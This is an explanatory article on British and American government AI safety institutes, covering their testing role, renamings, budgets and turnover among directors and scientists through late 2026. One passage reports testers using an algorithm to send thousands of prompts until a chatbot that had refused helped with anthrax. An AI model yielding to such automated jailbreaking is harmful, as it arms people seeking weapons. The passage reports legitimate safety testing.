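# Machine Learning Researchers and Civil Servants in Government AI Safety Institutes

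## What are government AI safety institutes, and why do they need both researchers and officials?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, researches the dangers they may pose and advises ministers on them. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023. By May 2026, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed similar bodies, as The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is among the largest and best funded. The American one is a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

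Government AI safety institutes run their own experiments on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. This work requires machine learning researchers and engineers, many of whom come from the companies whose models they now test. The technical staff work alongside career officials, the permanent government employees who handle policy, operations and security.

### What an institute does

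*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) set out the UK institute's first three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between government, companies, academics and other countries.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations test a model's safeguards. The New York Times described four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot for help making anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it complied. The testers share such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. Other evaluations measure ability. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the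 20 hours a skilled human hacker would need.

A good test result does not certify that a model is safe. The department wrote in 2023 that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions, because tests may miss the limits of what a model can do.

The institute's advice now reaches the prime minister. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter to Andy Burnham from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read part of it to a parliamentary committee the same day (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

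### Testing by consent

The UK institute is a unit inside a government department, not a regulator, and no law obliges a developer to let it test anything. It relies on voluntary access, and the most useful kind is pre-deployment testing, where the institute sees a model before the public does. Even when Prime Minister Burnham warned of a "tipping point" in November 2026, he only called on the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

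The UK institute has gained a fair amount of access to AI models with developers' consent. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, take this as a measure of how much trust the institute has won.

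It is less clear how much the AI Security Institute's testers see. The institute claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the companies discuss their safeguards but not their training, in which case the companies decide what the institute learns.

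The US centre also works through voluntary agreements. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses rival countries' AI systems and represents American interests abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", duties that do not appear in the British founding paper.

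### Names and parent departments

Both bodies have changed their names more often than their basic work.

| Country | Name | From | Parent department |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Foundation Model Taskforce, then Frontier AI Taskforce | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | DSIT |
| UK | AI Security Institute | February 2025 | DSIT; Cabinet Office after July 2026 |
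| US | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | NIST, part of the Department of Commerce |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | NIST |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 | NIST |

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak recalled that the pace was "surprising even to them". A taskforce preceded the institute, which Sunak announced that November at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

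The change of name from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025 narrowed the institute's work. The 2023 plan had included testing for bias and other harms to society. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute still studies some social questions, including how AI might influence people's views.

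The latest American name follows from a September 2026 order in which Donald Trump directed all federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Morales (2026) covered the order on 30 September in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. On the same day NIST updated its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). NIST's page for the centre does not date the centre's change of name, which most likely happened in late September or October and was in place by late November. The page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, under the initials CAISI.

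### Where the UK institute sits now

Burnham took office in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) that the business department would take over much of it and the culture department would get digital policy. The Cabinet Office announced on 22 July, in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), that it would take on AI strategy, the use of AI in public services, and the institute. Two days later, in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), it specified that they would sit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office.

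The administrative changes lagged behind. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department still had not been assigned a new place in government. At the end of November, the institute's website still named DSIT as its parent department.

The same office houses a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 taskforce that became the institute. It is meant to direct and carry out the government's whole AI strategy, including economic growth and better public services. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it politically. Ollie Ilott is the official in charge; Civil Service World reported his appointment in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

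Neither July announcement places the institute under the Taskforce. The two are in the same office and share at least one adviser, Jade Leung. She was the institute's chief technology officer until September and then became its vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The November letter suggests that the institute can also reach the prime minister directly.

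### Size and money

The institute has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times's figure of "roughly 100 employees" looks like the technical count reported as the total. In October 2026, the AI minister again referred to "over a hundred" technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

As of mid-2026, the British institute's funding was £66 million per financial year. The £360 million reported in The New York Times is the government's total backing. The US centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual funding at the exchange rate of the time.

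HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), announced a package of AI spending in October, and Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, put the institute's share at £120 million. If this is new money for a single year, it nearly triples the institute's budget; if it is spread over three years, it adds £40 million a year. The £500 million that Downing Street cites from the same Budget also pays for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

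Besides its funding, the institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Without large amounts of computing power, its researchers could do little of the work they did at their previous employers.

### Ministers, officials and researchers

Ministers are politicians whom the prime minister appoints and can dismiss. They make decisions and answer to Parliament for them. Career officials serve whichever party governs. They set out the options, warn of the drawbacks, and then carry out what the minister has chosen, even if they advised something else. Senior civil servants are the officials in the top few grades, who run large teams, control budgets and answer for the advice ministers receive. Ilott is a director general, one grade below a permanent secretary, the official who runs a department.

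Vallance has been on both sides of the line. As chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 Vallance gave ministers advice that they could ignore. As science minister, until the 2026 reshuffle, Vallance received such advice and had to decide. (In Washington the line falls lower, since each president fills several thousand government posts with political appointees.)

A researcher in an AI laboratory tries to build a better model or find something new, and an experiment may show within days whether an idea works. An official advises on decisions that somebody else makes, often after months of consultation with other departments, and it may never be clear whether the advice was right. An institute has to work at both speeds. The UK institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and few policy papers clear a government department in that time. Leung told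 The New York Times that what "keeps me up at night" is how fast the technology moves compared with governments.

Below the senior leaders, the institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call their time in government a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to go back, whereas a career official may expect to stay for decades. The institute has responded by building what it calls "a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the working habits of a private firm.

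### Why not just hire consultants?

A government could avoid all this by keeping its officials and paying outside experts to run tests when it needs them. The department argued against that in 2023, and its first reason was secrecy. Testers who check whether a model helps someone build a weapon have to know what the dangerous knowledge is, and much of it is secret. The department argued that only governments can run evaluations that depend on such knowledge.

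Trust was also a problem, because most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Few private organisations did such work, so governments had few to commission. Competition law and trade secrets also made companies wary of sharing information with one another, and a public body could act as a go-between.

The broadest argument, which the department made, is that governments cannot make good policy on AI until their officials understand it better. A consultant's report does little to improve that understanding if no official can judge whether it is any good. Narayan made a similar point about Britain's early laws on child labour in factories, which achieved little until 1833, when the state created inspectors who could enforce them. The comparison only partly fits, because the institute's researchers have expertise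 but no power like the inspectors' right to enter a mill without the owner's consent.

Some work seems to need both groups at once. In October 2026 the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, were planning how the state should respond to an incident caused by AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. Researchers can estimate how an agent might behave, but officials know who can order a system shut down and which departments to call.

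Parts of the 2023 case for doing this work inside government have since weakened. Cavanaugh and Singer count more than 12,500 people in a British AI assurance industry that has grown up around the institute, so there are now more outsiders to commission, even if few of them test frontier models. The institute also distributes over £15 million in grants to outside researchers. An in-house body has drawbacks too: a minister can redirect its work, as Kyle did in 2025, and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The argument for keeping the work inside government is strongest for weapons and cyber-attacks, where the tests draw on state secrets. The institute has also published research on whether chatbots can sway political opinions, and a university could do that kind of experiment just as well.

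## Who leads the UK institute, a scientist or an official?

A director and senior researchers have led the UK institute since 2023. The director runs the organisation and deals with ministers, and the researchers advise on what to study and how. In June 2026 the institute set out to make this a formal partnership between a Director and a Chief Research Officer of equal rank. A new director took over in August, but by early December the institute had not announced a Chief Research Officer, and its chief scientist and chief technology officer had both stepped down from those posts. Its two heads are now a technology entrepreneur who once advised Rishi Sunak on AI and a career official who used to manage its research teams.

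### Directors from Downing Street and GCHQ

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, co-founded the institute and became its chair. The AI Security Institute's *About* page still listed him as chair in June 2026, along with an advisory board of national security and machine learning figures such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Unlike Hogarth, the people who ran the institute from day to day came from inside government.

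Ollie Ilott, the founding director, had been deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister, according to the government profile *Ollie Ilott*. Private secretaries manage what reaches the prime minister and pass the decisions back to departments, and Ilott led the team that did this for domestic affairs. Before that he had worked on Brexit and on strategy for the government's Covid taskforce. He had no listed background in machine learning, but he knew how to get what he needed from the rest of government, and that was probably more important for a new unit that needed staff, money and computers.

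In August 2025 Ilott, the institute's founding director, became interim director general for AI at DSIT. The institute was one of his responsibilities there, so his successor answered to him.

That successor was Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency, who became interim director in autumn 2025. The institute confirmed the change only after the news site Transformer asked about it, according to the site's article *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont is harder to classify as a scientist or an official than Ilott. He had worked in government since 2007, and the profile *Adam Beaumont* credits him with crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents, but he had also led an AI research laboratory. He had little online presence, as is common among people from the intelligence world, and few of the researchers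 he came to lead probably knew his work.

Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, read the appointment as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. The shift towards security is better supported than the shift away from safety. An intelligence official suited a body that had put "Security" in its name eight months earlier. But under Beaumont the institute continued its research on alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and control (how to oversee systems that may not). By June 2026 its Alignment Project had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world.

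Beaumont also arrived when Liz Kendall had just replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary and Kanishka Narayan had become the minister responsible for the institute. The chief technology officer had just taken a second job in Downing Street.

### Who directed the research

Geoffrey Irving joined the institute in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist. Irving had previously led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. *Why I joined AISI*, which Irving wrote for other researchers considering the same move, explains that Irving had never worked in government before.

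*Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving's own account, describes a role closer to a senior adviser who moved between technical and policy discussions than to the head of research the title suggests. At first about 80 per cent of Irving's technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. By the end about 20 per cent concerned alignment, and the rest was spread across most of the institute's other research teams. Irving also did policy work within days of arriving, checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024.

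Irving was not the only senior scientist. Yarin Gal, a professor, had served as a research director, and Chris Summerfield held that title in June 2026. The institute has found such people hard to recruit. It advertised for a research director in August 2025 (AI Security Institute, *Research Director*, 2025), and in October 2026 it was again inviting expressions of interest in a research director post that would span the whole organisation.

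A career official, Nate Burnikell, was among those who managed the researchers. He entered the civil service through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds and then joined the Fast Stream, its graduate training scheme. He worked on the Covid taskforce and on the programme that housed Ukrainian refugees in British homes. He was head of safety at the 2023 taskforce before it became the institute, and rose to deputy director of its Research Unit, where he "set research strategy and led AISI's technical research and evaluation ...", according to the profile *Nate Burnikell*. On paper, the chief scientist advised the people carrying out that strategy.

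How the two men divided this in practice is not public. The arrangement makes some sense, since a research unit's strategy covers hiring, deadlines and which questions ministers need answered, as well as which experiments would answer them. The AI Security Institute uses the same pairing at lower levels. In a 2026 advert for a delivery lead, who turns a team's research plans into schedules and tasks, it described the job as being a partner to "the Deputy Director and Research Director".

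### Jade Leung's two jobs

Jade Leung joined the institute as neither a machine learning researcher nor a civil servant. She had led OpenAI's governance team, which worked on how companies and governments should manage AI. She left in 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer, Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, succeeding the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. She was to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary and split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

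This appealed to the institute because one of its leaders now had her own access to the prime minister, without having to send papers up through a director general and a permanent secretary. It was also an alternative to having two heads, because one person who understood the tests could explain them to the politician who had to act on them.

The second job meant that the institute was no longer her only concern, as Transformer pointed out at the time, and the job itself turned out to be broad. When she gave up both posts in September 2026, Narayan thanked her for building the institute, but also for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. The adviser's job included helping Britain profit from AI, so the institute's chief technology officer spent part of each week courting the industry whose products her colleagues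 were testing for flaws. Nothing suggests that this affected a test result.

### The "equal co-leaders" of June 2026

With Beaumont only an interim director and Irving preparing to leave, the AI Security Institute advertised for two new heads in early June 2026, a director (*Director AISI*) and a chief research officer (*Chief Research Officer*). *Director AISI* calls the pair "equal co-leaders" of an organisation of about 200 people, "jointly responsible for its strategy, delivery and reputation".

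| | Director | Chief Research Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Leads on | Policy, national security and operations | Scientific direction, technical capability and the impact of research |
| Particular duties | Work with the national security agencies; set aims for international cooperation; oversee governance, ethics, security, risk and spending | Own the technical vision; choose what the research focuses on as AI advances; act as a main source of technical judgement for the government |
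| Knowledge of AI | A strong understanding, or proof of being able to acquire it quickly | A significant body of original research on frontier AI |
| Other experience | Leading a complex, high-profile organisation; advising ministers and permanent secretaries | Probably leading large technical or scientific programmes |
| Expected stay | At least three years | At least one year |
| Vetting | Security Check, a clearance for regular work with secret material | The baseline check for people who work with government assets, plus any vetting the role requires |
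| Nationality | Ordinary civil service rules | The same rules, with another route for people who do not meet them |

The institute also offered the Chief Research Officer much more money, at least £230,000 a year against at most £162,500 for the Director.

The expected stay shows what the institute thought it could ask for, though neither person is contractually bound to it. Three years gives a director time to see several generations of models and get to know the ministers and agencies that matter. A researcher from an AI company might not agree to be away for much more than a year.

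The nationality rules follow the institute's usual practice. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. People in other jobs have to meet the civil service rules, which admit British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and many Europeans who already have settled status. The institute could therefore look for its chief researcher in California, but its director had to meet the civil service rules.

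The institute assessed a leading machine learning researcher much as it would assess a senior official. Candidates for both posts submitted a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words, and completed a fireside chat, a take-home task, an exercise with staff and a panel interview.

### What the adverts divide and what they leave shared

The division is clearest in the research programme. If cyber-attacks by AI agents start to look more urgent than AI help with biological weapons, the Chief Research Officer decides whether to move people from the biological work to the cyber work. The Director has no equivalent power, but leads the work with the national security agencies and is responsible for public money and for the rules on security, ethics and risk.

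The Director could decide much of what the institute studies without ever telling the Chief Research Officer what to study. For example, the Chief Research Officer might want to test whether a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Choosing that question is a scientific decision, but the Director is responsible for deciding whether the institute may hold the necessary information, who may see it, whether the trial is ethical and whether there is money for it.

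The Director and the Chief Research Officer are both supposed to give ministers "clear, timely and authoritative advice", a phrase that appears in both job adverts. The Director has to work with the Chief Research Officer to make sure that the advice rests on sound technical understanding and that a minister can use it. If one thinks a finding justifies a warning and the other thinks the evidence is weak, each has a mandate to tell the same minister.

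The Director and the Chief Research Officer also both deal with AI companies. The Chief Research Officer represents the government directly to the companies, and the Director works to secure their cooperation while keeping the institute independent. Since the institute tests models only with consent, a company that disliked a result could complain to whichever of the two seemed more sympathetic. Foreign governments would also have two people to talk to, although the Director sets the aims.

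The institute did not specify in either advert who decides when the two disagree, or what the chair's role is. In June, Ilott would probably have settled disagreements, since applicants for both jobs were to contact his office and the institute was part of his brief. He has since moved to the AI Taskforce, and it is unclear whether the institute's heads still answer to him.

### A director, a strategist and no chief researcher

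UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports that in August the institute announced Henry de Zoete as director and Burnikell as chief strategy officer, and that Beaumont went back to GCHQ. Burnikell had been there since before the institute had its name, and de Zoete had helped to create it, though UKTN presented both as newcomers.

De Zoete is neither a scientist nor a career official. He co-founded Look After My Bills, a service that moved households to cheaper energy deals, sold it in 2019, and has since invested in more than a hundred start-ups. He was also a special adviser (a political appointee who serves a particular minister) to the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove, and then digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. As Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024, he led the work that set up the institute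 and the Bletchley Park summit, according to the profile *Henry De Zoete*.

A Labour government brought De Zoete back in March 2026, in a part-time civil service post that involved attracting technology investment. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reported that the department would not say whether it had advertised that job or considered anyone else, but said it had followed the rules. De Zoete presumably became director through the open competition that began in June. He had advised a prime minister on AI and run a company, which fits what the institute had asked for, but he had not run a public body of 200 people.

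The June plan also called for a Chief Research Officer, but the institute had not announced one by early December. Burnikell has a different title, and his official biography shows nothing like the record of original research that the advert listed as essential. When the institute published its November letter to the prime minister, it described de Zoete and Burnikell as "AISI's Directors", so it still has two people at the top, but neither is a scientist.

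The institute may have found no suitable Chief Research Officer, or its preferred candidate may have turned it down. It may have chosen someone who has not started yet; it had warned applicants that the special route for foreign nationals could delay their start. Or it may have decided in August that Burnikell, who knew the research teams, could do enough of the job. Calling the two of them "Directors" fits the last explanation best, but this is weak evidence, and a Chief Research Officer could still join them.

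Other scientific leaders also left their posts over the same months. By late November the institute listed Irving as its "Former Chief Scientist". Leung stepped back at the end of September for personal reasons. When the Cabinet Office announced her move to vice-chair, it promised a new AI adviser for the prime minister but did not name a new chief technology officer. Leung combines her new government roles with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, and Irving planned to stay on as an adviser.

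So no single named person now holds scientific authority at the institute. Burnikell has the most experience of managing its research as a whole. Summerfield, if he is still research director, is the most senior scientist among its named staff. The team leaders below them know most about any particular result. That may be enough to keep good experiments going, but it is less clear who would settle an argument between two teams about what a result means, or tell a minister that the whole research programme was misdirected.

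### The case for two heads

The best reason to divide the job is that hardly anyone could do all of it. The institute wanted one person with a substantial record of frontier AI research and another who had advised ministers and permanent secretaries and answered for the advice. Each kind of experience takes years to acquire, usually at the same stage of a career, so if the institute insisted on both in one person, it would probably have to settle for someone mediocre at one of them.

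Having two leaders can also help the institute win the trust of both researchers and ministers. A researcher thinking of turning down a job at an AI company will want to know who will judge their work, and the institute expected its Chief Research Officer to attract "world-class researchers and engineers". A minister is more likely to want someone who can turn a test result into two or three options. Irving thought that friction with the rest of government had fallen over time because the institute used its freedom to produce results, which earned it more freedom. If so, the institute needs both officials to obtain that freedom and scientists to produce the results. Irving was recruiting a successor in the same essay and so had reason to sound optimistic, but had also seen the change firsthand over two years at the institute.

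Equal rank matters most when a finding is unwelcome, because a director can overrule a chief scientist who reports to them without anyone outside knowing. A co-leader with a separate line to ministers can insist that the ministers hear the result.

### The case against

That separate line is also the main objection to the arrangement. If the institute misses a dangerous capability, a minister will want to know whose fault it was, and "jointly responsible" is a poor answer. The Chief Research Officer chose the tests and the Director decided what was ready for a minister to read, so each could blame the other in good faith. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes the institute as working at "startup pace" while "carrying the accountabilities of government". Start-up founders can share power informally because few outsiders will ask who decided what, but officials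 have to expect that question.

Without a rule for settling disagreements, the arrangement depends on the scientist and the director getting on. Trust takes time to build, and the institute had three directors in the twelve months from August 2025. Under the June plan, the scientist might leave after one year and the director after three, so a director could have to build trust with a new scientist twice in one term.

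The two would not have been equal in practice either. The Director is responsible for the money and the security rules, and has the closer relationship with the intelligence agencies. The Chief Research Officer might at first lack the clearance to read everything the Director reads, and would then co-lead the institute without knowing some of the reasons for its decisions.

The institute's own history weakens the case for strict equality. Until the summer of 2026 it had one director at a time, supported by a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and research directors. This arrangement was evidently good enough for the institute to build up its technical staff and win access to Anthropic's Mythos. Equal rank might help it recruit a very senior researcher, who may not want to work under an official, but so far there is no sign that it did so in the June competition.

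Having strong scientists close by seems to matter more than whether one of them shares the director's rank. A director without a research background can ask a chief scientist whether a worrying result is real before taking it to the prime minister. De Zoete and Burnikell have to ask a research director, a team leader or a part-time adviser, and choose between their answers if they differ.

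## Why has the US centre changed leaders so often?

The US centre has had the same senior scientist for most of its existence, while its directors have changed repeatedly. Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment research at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety in 2024 and still held the post in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In that time the centre lost one director soon after the presidency changed hands, another within days of his being chosen, and a third after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

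The centre has had so many leaders partly because it belongs to the Commerce Department but the White House has taken a growing role in managing it. A director therefore needs the confidence of the department, the White House and the researchers.

| Head of the centre | Background | Period | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic policy | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left soon after Trump took office |
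| Unclear | | February 2025 to April 2026 | |
| Collin Burns | Research at OpenAI and Anthropic | April 2026 | Lost the job within days |
| Chris Fall | Government science administration | April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Engineering professor; director of NIST | From July 2026 | Still acting director in November |

### A policy official and a researcher

Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's commerce secretary, appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the first director in February 2024. Kelly had worked on economic policy in Biden's White House and helped write his 2023 executive order on AI, but she was not a machine learning researcher. Christiano joined two months later to design and run the tests. From the start, the US centre had a policy official in charge and a scientist under her, whereas the UK institute advertised for two leaders of equal rank in 2026.

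NIST was an unusual home for them. It is best known for measurement science and technical standards, most of which companies follow by choice, and it has a reputation for staying out of politics. That reputation was useful to a body that needed AI companies to hand over their models voluntarily. But a small unit inside a standards agency has little access to the president, and a director who came from the president's own staff could provide some. Kelly's connections were to Biden, however, and she left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump's inauguration.

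Three days after taking office, Trump signed an order revoking many of Biden's AI policies (The Information, 2026). His administration also pushed out most of the AI specialists Biden had hired across government (Political Wire, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden*, 2025), although that report was about people who used AI to improve public services, not people who tested it. When Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, renamed the centre in June 2025, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

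It is not clear who ran the centre for the next ten months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites* describes Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost "in about a year", but names only Fall and Burns. The unnamed chief may be Kelly, who had left 17 months earlier, or somebody who held the job in between. The centre may have had no permanent director for up to 14 months.

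Testing continued despite the changes in leadership. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senator Budd's office (2026) later cited it as an example of the centre's value. A team with a settled head of research can evidently do good technical work without a director for a while, but it has a harder time defending its budget or being heard in the White House.

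### Four days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as director. He had worked at OpenAI and had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. His appointment would have put a frontier AI researcher above the policy officials, reversing the arrangement of 2024. By 23 April the department had replaced him with Chris Fall.

In one of two accounts of what happened, the White House pushed Burns out after four days in the job. Ian Duncan reported this in the Washington Post, and Ben's Bites' *Sources* passed it on. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, added from the same report that officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The government was then fighting Anthropic in court, after the company told the Pentagon not to use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous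 weapons.

Mitchell reported in the conservative Daily Signal that Burns never fully took up the job. Her sources told her that the Commerce Department had picked him but chose Fall while Burns was still in "the onboarding process". An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell wrote that the hiring would have mattered because of the quarrel with Anthropic, but she did not say that the quarrel led to the change. An earlier version of her article said Burns "would leave" the centre, according to a note under the article.

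The two accounts could describe the same four days, since new federal employees usually spend their first days on onboarding. They differ on whether Burns had formally become director and, more importantly, on who made the decision. If the Post is right, the White House overruled the department, whereas if the Daily Signal is right, the department reversed its own decision.

The Post's account of the reason is more convincing, because the department's only explanation, "a different direction", explains nothing. Most later reports follow the Post. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article of 8 November carried by ABC News, says that the centre's director "was hired and then fired within days", though the AP may have been relying on the Post.

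Either way, somebody failed to check Burns's background. His LinkedIn profile listed his time at Anthropic, and anyone in the White House could have looked it up. Commerce probably hired him without asking the people who would object. The objection seems to have been to Anthropic rather than to AI companies in general, since Christiano had come from OpenAI and stayed. A candidate could not have known a year or two earlier which company would be a problem.

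### Chris Fall's three months

Fall was a safer choice for the White House. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and worked on national security in the White House science office. He had also held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and had just spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He knew how the federal government buys and manages science, but his career had not been in machine learning. The UK institute advertised for a Director and a Chief Research Officer that June, and Fall would have suited the Director's job much better.

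His time in charge began well. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. Later that month the department took details of the agreements off its website without saying why. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

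Fall resigned on 20 July, which Mitchell (2026) first reported in *SCOOP: Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*. He does not seem to have given a public reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary" (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*). But when the department introduced Fall in April, it called him "the next Director" and said he had the scientific leadership to make America first in the world at testing frontier models, which is an odd way to describe a temporary appointee.

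Some evidence supports the official's version. Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, took office on 30 June and had been reviewing candidates for "the past several weeks" before Fall left, so he must have started looking for a replacement almost as soon as he arrived. This suggests that the department knew by early July that Fall was leaving, but it does not show that anyone had planned the departure in April.

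Raman, Fall's former superior, became acting director. He is an engineer and former dean of engineering at Purdue University, and the Senate had just confirmed him as head of NIST. NIST (2026) announced the confirmation on 6 July. The Commerce Department said it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks.

### Who was in charge?

By the time Fall arrived, the Commerce Department was no longer managing the centre alone. Around mid-April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to manage it with him: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates the government's cybersecurity work. A senior Commerce official described the invitation to The Information in October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

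Burns lost the job that month. Lutnick may have brought the two men in to prevent another appointment that the White House would reject, or they may already have been involved when it rejected Burns. The reported date, "six months ago", is too vague to show which came first.

A letter from Republican senator Ted Budd supports the Commerce official's account. On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios because he wanted the centre to be able to publish its research again, and he only sent Lutnick a copy. He asked them to "continue to allow" the centre to do its work. At least one senator therefore thought the two White House officials could give the centre orders.

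Fall formally reported to the head of NIST, who reported to Lutnick, but in practice he also had to satisfy Kratsios and Cairncross. There is no public record of how these four divided decisions about staff, tests and publications, and they may never have written it down.

The White House was also divided. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June that Cairncross was in a worsening dispute with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. David Sacks, who had shaped much of Trump's AI policy, had stepped back from daily work, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. A director of the centre might lose the support of one of these people by winning over another.

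The arguments over Anthropic's newest models that month showed how little influence Fall's position gave him. He held technical meetings with the company, and officials briefed him on what the models could do. But many others took part, and one source told Axios that the government had involved far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally need (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)). Transformer concluded that the centre had only a marginal role in the decisions, which resulted from a contest between people with better access to the president.

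### Closer to the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists three other members, none of them from the Commerce Department: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring.

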